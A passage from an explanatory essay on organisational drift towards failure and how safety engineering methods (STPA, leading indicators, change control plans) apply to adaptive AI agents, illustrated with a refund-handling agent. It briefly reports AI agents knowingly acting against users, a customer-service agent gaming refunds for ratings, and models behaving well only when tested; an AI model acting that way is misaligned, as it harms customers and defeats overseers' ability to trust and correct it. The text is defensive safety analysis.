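change in perceived risk = (risk suggested by common failures − perceived risk) ÷ delay

Engineers learn to prevent common failures, so perceived risk falls. The regulator trusts the operator more and allows it to keep less capacity for preventing disasters. Meanwhile the operator gives up some safety for productivity. If *L* is the likelihood of a disastrous event and *C* is the remaining capacity to prevent one, then:

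size of disaster = max(0, *L* − *C*) × impact

Nothing happens while *C* exceeds *L*, however small the difference becomes. In this model, unlike in Rasmussen's diagram, the false confidence comes from a real achievement. The engineers have made the plant more reliable day to day, and everyone takes this as evidence that it is also safe from rare disasters, which may have different causes.

Neither simulation can show that real organisations drift, since the modellers built drift in. In the second model, one equation lowers the operator's safety level whenever productivity is below its target. The quantities in the shipping model have no real units, and Nizar and colleagues tested it only with extreme scenarios, not against any company's records. Größler, who built a similar model of the Bhopal accident, calls such work "conceptual" simulation and argues that it can still provide insight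 if researchers use it cautiously. His argument is fair, because the simulations show that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, which is hard to judge from a diagram. They can also help researchers compare remedies, and Helferich (2016) proposed using one to find which unsafe actions would make a healthcare process drift fastest. Researchers would need to observe real organisations to learn how often and how fast they drift.

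### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once we know what happened. *Probative Blindness* describes how this bias can shape accounts of accidents, which often focus on why people kept believing they were safe. After the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, for example, the safety authority criticised the operators for not understanding what a vapour cloud explosion could do. The authority was comparing what the operators believed with a danger that the explosion had since revealed.

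The warnings in these cases may look clear because investigators searched backwards from the accident. Hardly any of the problems behind the shuttle programme's thousands of waivers ever destroyed a shuttle. A defender of drift theory can reply that some warnings were explicit at the time. Boisjoly wrote his memo about the seals six months before *Challenger*'s last flight, so hindsight cannot have influenced what he wrote, though it may still have affected which memos investigators chose to read.

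Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 organisations each carry out 5,000 operations. In 100, the risk doubles as in the example above, and in the other 900 it stays at 1 in 100,000. On average, about 27 of the drifting organisations and 44 of the steady ones have an accident. Drift makes an accident more than five times as likely, but most of the accidents happen without it. Since nearly every organisation adapts its rules in some way, an investigator who looked only at the accidents would probably find relaxed rules in the steady organisations too, and blame drift for accidents it did not cause. The investigator would also miss the 73 organisations that drifted and had no accident.

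Researchers can't know how dangerous adaptation is without counting the adaptations that did no harm, and hardly anyone records those. Claims about how common drift is therefore deserve caution. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can we stop giants failing us*, a business school article about Boeing and other large companies, reports "a general tendency for organisations to drift towards failure". Famous failures can't establish this tendency, because companies that tightened their standards in time rarely become famous for it.

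Researchers have a practical reason for studying accidents, since without one the clues are fuzzier and sometimes absent, as Grotan (2011) points out in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*. He calls practical drift and the normalization of deviance "powerful metaphors" for understanding how organisations fail. Investigators can use a metaphor to decide where to look, but not to predict which organisation will fail next.

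### Can anything refute the theory?

Drift can explain both an accident and a long safe record, because a system may be drifting without having reached the boundary yet. If no observation could count against a theory, the fact that it explains past accidents is only weak evidence for it.

The theory becomes testable if we ask whether each accident would have happened under the original arrangement. Inspections at the 1985 interval would probably have revealed the worn nut on Flight 261 in time. NASA's original standard allowed no damage to the seals, so keeping to it would have grounded the shuttle in 1981. One faulty sensor could not have activated the first version of MCAS in ordinary flight. In these three cases the relaxation mattered, even though Boeing's was not gradual. The answer is unclear for the Black Hawks, because some of the original rules could not have worked together, and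 for the *Herald*, because its earlier practice is unknown.

Some accidents would fail this test. In *The seduction of drift in safety*, the critic Robert Long asks of the theory, "drift from what to what?" He argues that people are fallible from the start, so there is no perfect state to drift away from. This is a good objection to any account that treats the original standard as safe. The shuttle's joint, for example, was defective before anyone relaxed the limit on damage. But drift only requires that an operation start with more safety margin than it has later, as Alaska's did under its 1985 schedule.

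Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, offers a rival explanation for some accidents. He argues that they are unavoidable because engineers' theories and tests can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988. Returning to the original standard would not prevent such an accident, since the standard rests on the same mistaken belief. Both explanations can apply at once, because an organisation that uses up margin also loses its protection against whatever its engineers have misunderstood.

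### Measuring drift in advance

Drift theory makes one prediction that researchers can check without waiting for an accident. If the gradients are real, more changes should reduce cost or effort than increase it. Before the crash, Alaska Airlines made seven changes to its two jackscrew intervals, and six of them lengthened an interval. If each change had been a coin toss between lengthening and shortening, six or more of the seven would have lengthened an interval about 6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, particularly as the airline is in the comparison because it crashed, but anyone could make the same count for every critical task at every airline.

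In health care, *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* (Wiig et al.) proposes using reports from patients and their families to monitor how close a hospital is to the safety boundary. Families see things that staff have stopped noticing. A hospital would still need to show that such reports rise before patients come to harm.

The best measurements made in advance come from AI. Anthropic recorded how approvals changed over hundreds of sessions, Shao and colleagues tested self-training models every ten steps, and Vaid fixed his predictions before he ran his experiments. These studies avoid hindsight bias and show that behaviour can shift as the theory predicts, but they don't show how much more often the shifted systems have serious accidents. There appears to be no study that does what this would take, which is to measure drift in many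 organisations or AI systems and follow them long enough to compare how often serious accidents happen in those that drifted and in the rest.

### The argument that old lessons apply to AI

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so unfamiliar that its developers must reinvent safety from scratch. Whatever a system is made of, they argue, its accidents come from the way people, incentives, organisations and machines interact. They name six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn:

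- they misjudge risk;
- they reward growth over safety;
- they are always in a rush;
- they suppress bad news;
- they assume that safe parts make a safe whole;
- they push responsibility down to operators and users.

Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off a run and its collapse. In this form of drift, people leave the operation as it is and change how they measure its safety. An AI developer faces the same temptation when its models approach a capability threshold it can redefine.

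An Uber test car that struck and killed someone in 2018 raised the question of who was responsible. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. People who serve only as a backup tend to lose track of the situation, as developers do when they respond to permission prompts.

Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running, to show that software is no exception. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, for example, the "error budget" is 0.1 per cent, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the engineers have used it up, they can delay new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually override this, but the culture discourages it, and they have to explain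 the decision in a written review afterwards.

The precedent shows that a software company can bind itself to a rule despite commercial pressure, but it only partly carries over to safety. Kroll and colleagues note that reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineers try to eliminate losses. Outages are also frequent, obvious and bad for business, so the company gets constant feedback on its reliability. A rare catastrophe may provide that feedback only once, and the people harmed may be outside the company.

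Their case is strong where people and organisations drift, as with lax approvals or revised policies, but less complete for the AI itself. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a distraction from harms happening now. But METR has catalogued agents that knowingly acted against their users' intentions, which a jackscrew or a rubber seal cannot do. They also leave open whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification.

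### What is different about AI

**Speed.** An aircraft that flies five times a day takes almost three years to complete 5,000 flights. A group of AI agents that takes a million actions a day completes 5,000 in about seven minutes. If risk rises with use, a yearly audit is too slow for the agents. But their operators can collect evidence much faster. Ruling out an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 operations without an accident, which the agents complete in just over seven hours. This evidence is reliable only if the agents stay the same during those hours and somebody would notice any harm.

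**Identical copies.** Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1 per cent chance of drifting across the safety boundary this year. About ten will cross it, and the other 990 can learn from them. If all 1,000 instead rely on the same AI model, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of crossing each year, the average is still ten hospitals a year. But in 99 years out of 100 none cross and nobody learns anything, and in the remaining year they all cross together. Differences between workplaces limit the damage and provide early warnings. The three abnormally worn jackscrews in Alaska's fleet could have provided such a warning. Identical copies have the advantage that a test or repair of one applies to all. Agents that keep their own memories gradually become different from each other, so they lose some of this advantage.

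**Changes to the model itself.** When Alaska Airlines greased its jackscrews less often, an engineer could list the parts that depended on the grease. Developers can't list which of a model's abilities and habits depend on what they change. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer has to test behaviour it never meant to change.

Software tools automatically keep an exact history of every version, and Kroll and colleagues consider software easier to trace than many other engineered products. However, they add that developers record their decisions about changing goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. A team can therefore have a complete history of its code but no explanation of why anyone changed it, which is roughly what investigators found in Alaska's maintenance records. Measurements over time can also mislead, because a count of a component's errors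 may no longer mean the same thing after engineers split that component in two.

The clearest advantage of AI models is that they can be reversed quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while NASA needed years of redesign and testing to replace the shuttle's joint. But restoring a model does not recover a deleted database or a leaked file. It also doesn't change the permissions that users have granted in the meantime, so a developer who returns to last month's model may still be running it with broader permissions than it had then.

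## How to let an AI system adapt within safe limits

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o only after its staff noticed that something was wrong. A company that lets an AI system change has to decide beforehand what the system must never do, how to tell if it is getting closer to doing it, and who would then act.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds. At first the agent can pay up to £50. It does well, so the shop raises the limit to £200, then lets it make goodwill payments and save notes on past cases, and finally lets it change the account a refund goes to. Each step saves staff time, but this could go wrong. Shao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent that came to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

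### Finding the hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method, based on Leveson's work, for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst starts from the harm and works back to its causes, whereas in many older methods the analyst lists the parts and asks how each could fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

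First, the shop lists the losses it is unwilling to accept, the hazards that could lead to them, and the safety constraints that would prevent the hazards. A constraint is usually the hazard turned round:

| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The shop loses money | The refund system pays money that the shop does not owe | It must pay only what the shop owes |
| Customers lose money | It leaves a valid claim unpaid after ten days | It must pay every valid claim within ten days |
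| Strangers get customers' money or data | It sends a refund or personal details to the wrong person | It must send these only to the customer concerned |

The first two constraints conflict, since an agent can avoid overpaying by refusing everybody. The list should not include causes, such as "the model misreads the order". An analyst who starts with a cause may overlook payments that go wrong even though the model read everything correctly. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. For example, the shop must detect a wrong payment within a day and stop any more like it.

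The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In the shop, managers set targets for the refund team, the team sets the agent's limits, the agent orders payments, and payment software makes them. Payment totals and customer ratings come back up. The diagram shows that nobody finds out whether the shop owed the money. It should also include whatever changes the agent, such as its saved notes or a new version of the model, because otherwise the analysis treats the agent as fixed.

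Third, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | The agent pays a refund | The team changes the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A customer returns a faulty kettle and gets nothing | Errors rise, but the team does not lower the limit |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The agent refunds an order for the second time | The team raises the limit for a type of claim that nobody has audited |
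| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse has received the kettle | The team raises the limit again before auditing refunds under the last one |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A monthly credit continues after the shop has fixed the fault | A temporary Christmas limit is still in force in March |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, although an analyst can still miss examples of each. The last column matters most for drift, because if the shop analyses only the agent's commands, it will leave out the decisions that gradually give the agent more power.

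In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. The agent might pay twice because the order database updates only overnight, or because it follows a saved note to calm angry customers with a second payment. A correct command can also fail to take effect. If the team lowers the limit at noon while 300 payments are waiting, the software may still pay all 300 under the old limit. The shop can prevent this by having the software check each payment against the current limit just before making it.

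STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst can't drop double payments from the list just because the payment software is supposed to reject duplicates. This precaution is sensible because defence in depth decays, but it makes the analysis longer, and the shop gets no estimate of how likely each problem is.

### Turning assumptions into leading indicators

The analysis leaves the shop with a list of things that have to stay true. They support its safety case, the documented argument that the agent is safe enough for this use. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes monitoring such assumptions directly. For each one, the shop would record a leading indicator, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption no longer holds:

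| Assumption | Leading indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only what the shop owes | Wrong payments in a weekly random audit of 400 refunds | More than 8 | Return to the previous limit |
| Staff examine the claims that the agent passes to them | Share of planted false claims that staff approve each month | More than 10% | Give each person fewer claims |
| Reviewers can keep up with proposed changes | Average review time each month | Twice the first year's average | Add reviewers and grant no new authority until the time falls |
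| The shop can manage without the agent | Claims that staff handle in a one-day drill each quarter | Fewer than half of a normal day's claims | Train more staff before the agent takes on more |

The third row adapts one of Leveson's examples from NASA. A slow safety review does no harm by itself, but if reviews take too long, engineers start to work around them. Some changes, such as selling in a new country, need no indicator because the shop knows they are coming. Leveson calls these signposts, and the shop can decide in advance that each will trigger a new analysis.

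A lower threshold catches a rise in errors sooner but causes more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Suppose 1 per cent of refunds are wrong when the agent starts, or about 4 in each weekly sample of 400. By chance alone, a sample will contain more than 8 wrong refunds in about 2 per cent of weeks, so an audit that raises the alarm above 8 will give roughly one false alarm a year. If the true error rate doubles, the audit will raise the alarm in about 41 per cent of weeks, which gives it almost a nine in ten chance of doing so within a month.

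The shop should choose the threshold and the action in advance, because people tend to explain away a warning that would be expensive to act on. Leveson reports that the high-temperature alarm at the Bhopal plant gave no early warning because somebody had raised its threshold after the refrigeration unit was turned off.

Leveson would choose indicators by asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and then rank them by how bad the result of that failure would be. She advises against choosing them by estimated probability. One lithium-ion battery problem on the Boeing 787 was assumed to occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

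This avoids false precision, but nearly any assumption about people or software could plausibly fail. Leveson herself reports that NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month just before the loss of *Columbia*, and none helped to predict it. A small refund team can watch perhaps a dozen, so it will need to judge likelihood roughly, as well as severity.

### Measuring risk after each change

An indicator can show that one safeguard has weakened, but not how much the overall risk has grown. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, try to calculate that increase while a system is in use. They use "dynamic assurance" to mean continued, justified confidence that the risk is still at the approved level.

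One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera and a neural network. To keep it from running off the side, one safeguard switches off the neural network if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, and another applies emergency brakes. In 32 tests before release, the first safeguard worked 24 times, or 75 per cent.

To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operators let them stray further before the switch-off. In the next ten runs, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition. Adding these runs to the tests gives a new estimate of how often it works:

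(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 71 per cent

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see, since this is when the aircraft needs the safeguard. They put both figures into a model of how the safeguards combine, and the chance of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to about 2.4 in 100,000. The risk ratio compares the new risk with the approved one:

2.386 ÷ 1.5998 ≈ 1.49

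The risk has risen by half but is still "low" on the usual chart of broad risk categories. The operators then also delay the emergency brakes, and the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and exceeds the approved target. No aircraft has left the runway, so a manager who counted accidents would see no difference between the three arrangements.

The calculation works only if the operators keep the original definition of failure. If they counted only breaches of the new, looser limit, they could miss some or all of the four failures. NASA lost its point of comparison for the shuttle's seals in much the same way.

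The numbers are illustrative, and ten runs are too few to show much. A safeguard that still worked 75 per cent of the time would have about a 22 per cent chance of failing at least four times in ten runs. A refund agent handles thousands of claims, so the shop can measure changes far more reliably than the operators of a few aircraft can.

Suppose the agent's error rate rises by 15 per cent every quarter, and the manager accepts any rise of up to 20 per cent on the quarter before. The manager will accept every rise, and after five the rate will have doubled (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). The risk ratio relative to the first quarter passes 1.5 after only three rises. The shop should track the cost of errors as well as their rate, because if the average wrong payment grows from £30 to £120 as the limit rises, an unchanged error rate costs four times as much.

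A fixed baseline also takes work to maintain. The shop has to keep running its original tests even after they seem easy, and add new ones for frauds nobody had thought of when the agent started. If it replaces the old tests instead, it can no longer tell how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

The shop could train or instruct the agent not to overpay. Training makes a bad payment less likely but can't rule it out, and Dobbe considers it dangerous to rely on an AI model alone to keep every safety constraint. The payment software should therefore enforce some limits itself. It could refuse any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid, and stop paying when the day's refunds reach £5,000. Neither the agent's saved notes nor a persuasive customer can alter these limits.

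The limits have to cover totals, or the agent could get round a £50 limit by making three payments of £40. They will also block some valid refunds, especially on the day the shop recalls a popular product. Simple software can't check whether a kettle was faulty, so fixed limits reduce the size of a loss more than the number of wrong decisions.

Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible is easy to follow here. The team's screen could show how much of the daily limit the agent has used, and how the latest audit compares with the first. His warning also applies, because once the £5,000 limit exists, a manager may decide that the weekly audit is no longer worth the trouble if the shop can't lose more than that in a day. The shop could still lose up to £1.8 million a year. It should record what each protection is for, and separately review any proposal to relax one because another exists.

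Dobbe repeats three of Leveson's principles for people who supervise automation. Supervisors should have more than one way to intervene, be able to act in steps with time to see the effect, and be able to notice and undo an error before it does serious harm. The shop could let staff cancel a single payment, suspend one type of claim or stop the agent altogether. It could also hold each payment for an hour to give staff time to catch errors, though customers would get their money an hour later.

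### Widening the agent's authority

Before the agent gets a higher limit, a new tool or a new type of claim, the shop should repeat the third and fourth steps of STPA for everything the change affects. Boeing did not do this fully when it extended MCAS to low speeds. In the shop's case, a thief gains little by impersonating a customer as long as refunds go back to the card that paid. Letting the agent send refunds to a different account for convenience would remove that protection, which nobody may have listed.

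Such reviews take time, so there will be exceptions. If claims pile up before Christmas, the shop might raise the limit to £200 until 15 January. The software should then restore the old limit automatically unless someone decides to renew the exception. NASA's thousands of waivers are a warning that renewals can become routine. The shop can reduce that danger by requiring fresh evidence for each renewal and showing how many times the exception has been renewed. Automatic expiry means that a useful exception will sometimes lapse at a bad moment.

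*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something similar for whole AI systems. A certificate would allow one system to do one job in one jurisdiction. It would expire, and regulators could revoke it after a serious incident. The system would have to pass on every measure separately, so good records could not make up for a weak means of shutting it down. This is only a proposal, and it depends on someone being able to score things like "alignment" reliably.

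A staged release limits the damage from a mistake in the review. The shop gives the agent its new power over 1 per cent of claims, compares the results with those from the other claims, and then moves to 10 per cent. If the results are bad, it restores the earlier model, notes and permissions together. Releasing in stages delays the savings, and the shop may never recover money it has already paid out. Small stages can also miss rare problems. If 3,000 claims include no serious fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

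### Reporting and independent review

Every time the payment software refuses a refund, the shop has a near miss to study. Staff will notice others, such as a customer who boasts online about fooling the agent. Dobbe lists common reasons people don't report near misses: the reporting system is hard to use, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear somebody will use the report against them or a colleague. Reports usually increase when a company removes these obstacles, so a manager whose bonus depends on a low incident count has a reason to leave them in place.

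For the same reason, the people who watch the indicators should not have to meet the refund team's targets. Leveson suggests having an independent group monitor the system and giving it the power to act. This adds salaries and delays, and the group's members know less about the work than the refund team does. The group also needs its own budget, which NASA's safety staff at each space centre lacked.

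### What is harder when the system is an AI

In STPA, a controller needs an accurate model of what it controls. Dobbe uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show what can happen without one. The authorities used a system that classified people by risk, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the analysis should have included what a wrong classification would do to a family. The refund shop could make a milder version of this mistake if it measured only the fraud its agent prevented and never checked the claims the agent refused.

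*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to list ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. Several are familiar from older accidents. An organisation may relax its rules after a quiet period, taking the lack of accidents as proof that it never needed the rules. Or it may know that it should switch the system off but depend on it too much to do so. If the shop dismisses most of its refund staff after a good year, it may be unable to use its off switch, which is why the table of indicators includes a drill.

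Other items on the list are specific to AI. The system may act faster than its supervisors can respond, or have abilities that testing did not reveal. It may behave well in tests because it recognises them, and pursue other goals when it thinks nobody is watching. The weekly audit of real refunds gives some protection against this, provided the agent can't tell which refunds the auditors will pick. An AI may also disobey a command because it understands better than its supervisors what they want. If the agent refuses to pay a refund because it has spotted a fraud that staff missed, the refusal helps the shop, but it also shows that the shop's commands don't always work.

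Barrett and colleagues analyse only the simplest arrangement, in which people directly supervise a system containing AI that is already in use. They leave out groups of interacting agents and systems that modify their own training. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They leave open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than its supervisors. They suggest that if no arrangement could control such a system, its designers might at least learn from the analysis that they should not build it.

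### Change control plans for medical AI

Manufacturers that want to improve their medical software normally need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI.

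A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the software still finds at least a set share of the strokes in a fixed collection of scans. Using the software on children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

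The FDA therefore reviews the limits of adaptation in advance, before the manufacturer spends money on a particular update. It also asks manufacturers to assess the joint effect of their changes, because changes that are harmless individually can cause problems together, as they did in GPT-4o.

The law also fixes a baseline for comparison. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If that earlier device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one the manufacturer has since changed under the plan. This stops changes made under the plan from shifting the baseline. But the new device can become the baseline for the next, so a series of small differences can still add up.

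The refund shop could write a similar plan. The plan might let the team raise the limit to £100 after three months of good audits, but always require a full review for any change to where the money goes.

### Waymo and California's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has expanded its service in stages. It tested driverless freeway trips with its own employees for nearly two years before offering them to the public in November 2025. A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Because freeway driving was a separate step, a regulator could withdraw it and leave the rest of the service running.

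California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another had appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, Fortune reported that month, so the department acted on near misses. The ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, and a period without trouble will not be enough on its own.

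Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That was prudent, because cars running much the same software are likely to have the same fault wherever they are. The episode also shows a limit of expanding city by city, which restricts how many people a fault can affect at first but may not reveal the fault until the cars have met enough unusual road closures.

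Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, which led to earlier restrictions and corrective actions. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem, but the same hazard returned within six months. It is unclear whether the repair was inadequate or the November closure differed from those in May. There is also no evidence that the cars had become worse over time, so the weakness may have been there from the start rather than caused by drift. In either case, a company that wants its permission back should have to show that its cars handle many varied closures correctly, including ones its engineers did not use to develop the repair.

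### Evidence that the measures work

The most direct trial of assumption-based indicators took place at a drinking water treatment plant. Using an extension of STPA, researchers found 43 warning signs, only 6 of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system, according to Leveson's 2015 paper. This shows that the method finds signs that experienced people missed but consider useful, though not that the signs prevented an accident. Barrett and colleagues cite a similar result for AI, in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods may miss.

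Leveson presents SUBSAFE, a US Navy safety programme, as an example of success over decades. The Navy set it up in 1963 after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. It concentrates on keeping water out of the hull and recovering from flooding. It combines regular audits with a separation of powers, so that the manager responsible for cost and schedule needs someone else's agreement to depart from the technical standards. In the half-century before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. By the time Leveson's book appeared in 2011, it had lost one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

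A change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But submarine design and training also improved over those decades, and the Navy adopted all the parts of SUBSAFE together, so nobody can say how much the audits or the independent authority contributed. Leveson makes the broader claim that many industries, particularly aviation, have used the systems approach to reduce accident rates significantly. That effect is also hard to isolate, because aviation gained better engines, navigation and pilot training as well.

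For AI, the best evidence comes from short experiments on single measures. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and Mao and colleagues' memory filter reduced harm but somewhat worsened performance on ordinary work. No study appears to have compared accident rates with and without expiring exceptions, or with and without staged increases in an agent's authority.

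A refund agent would be a good place to run such a trial, because wrong payments happen often enough to measure and rarely do lasting harm. The shop could randomly assign half its product categories to expiring exceptions and the other half to open-ended ones. After a year, it could compare how far the refund limits had risen in each half and how much money it had lost on wrong payments.
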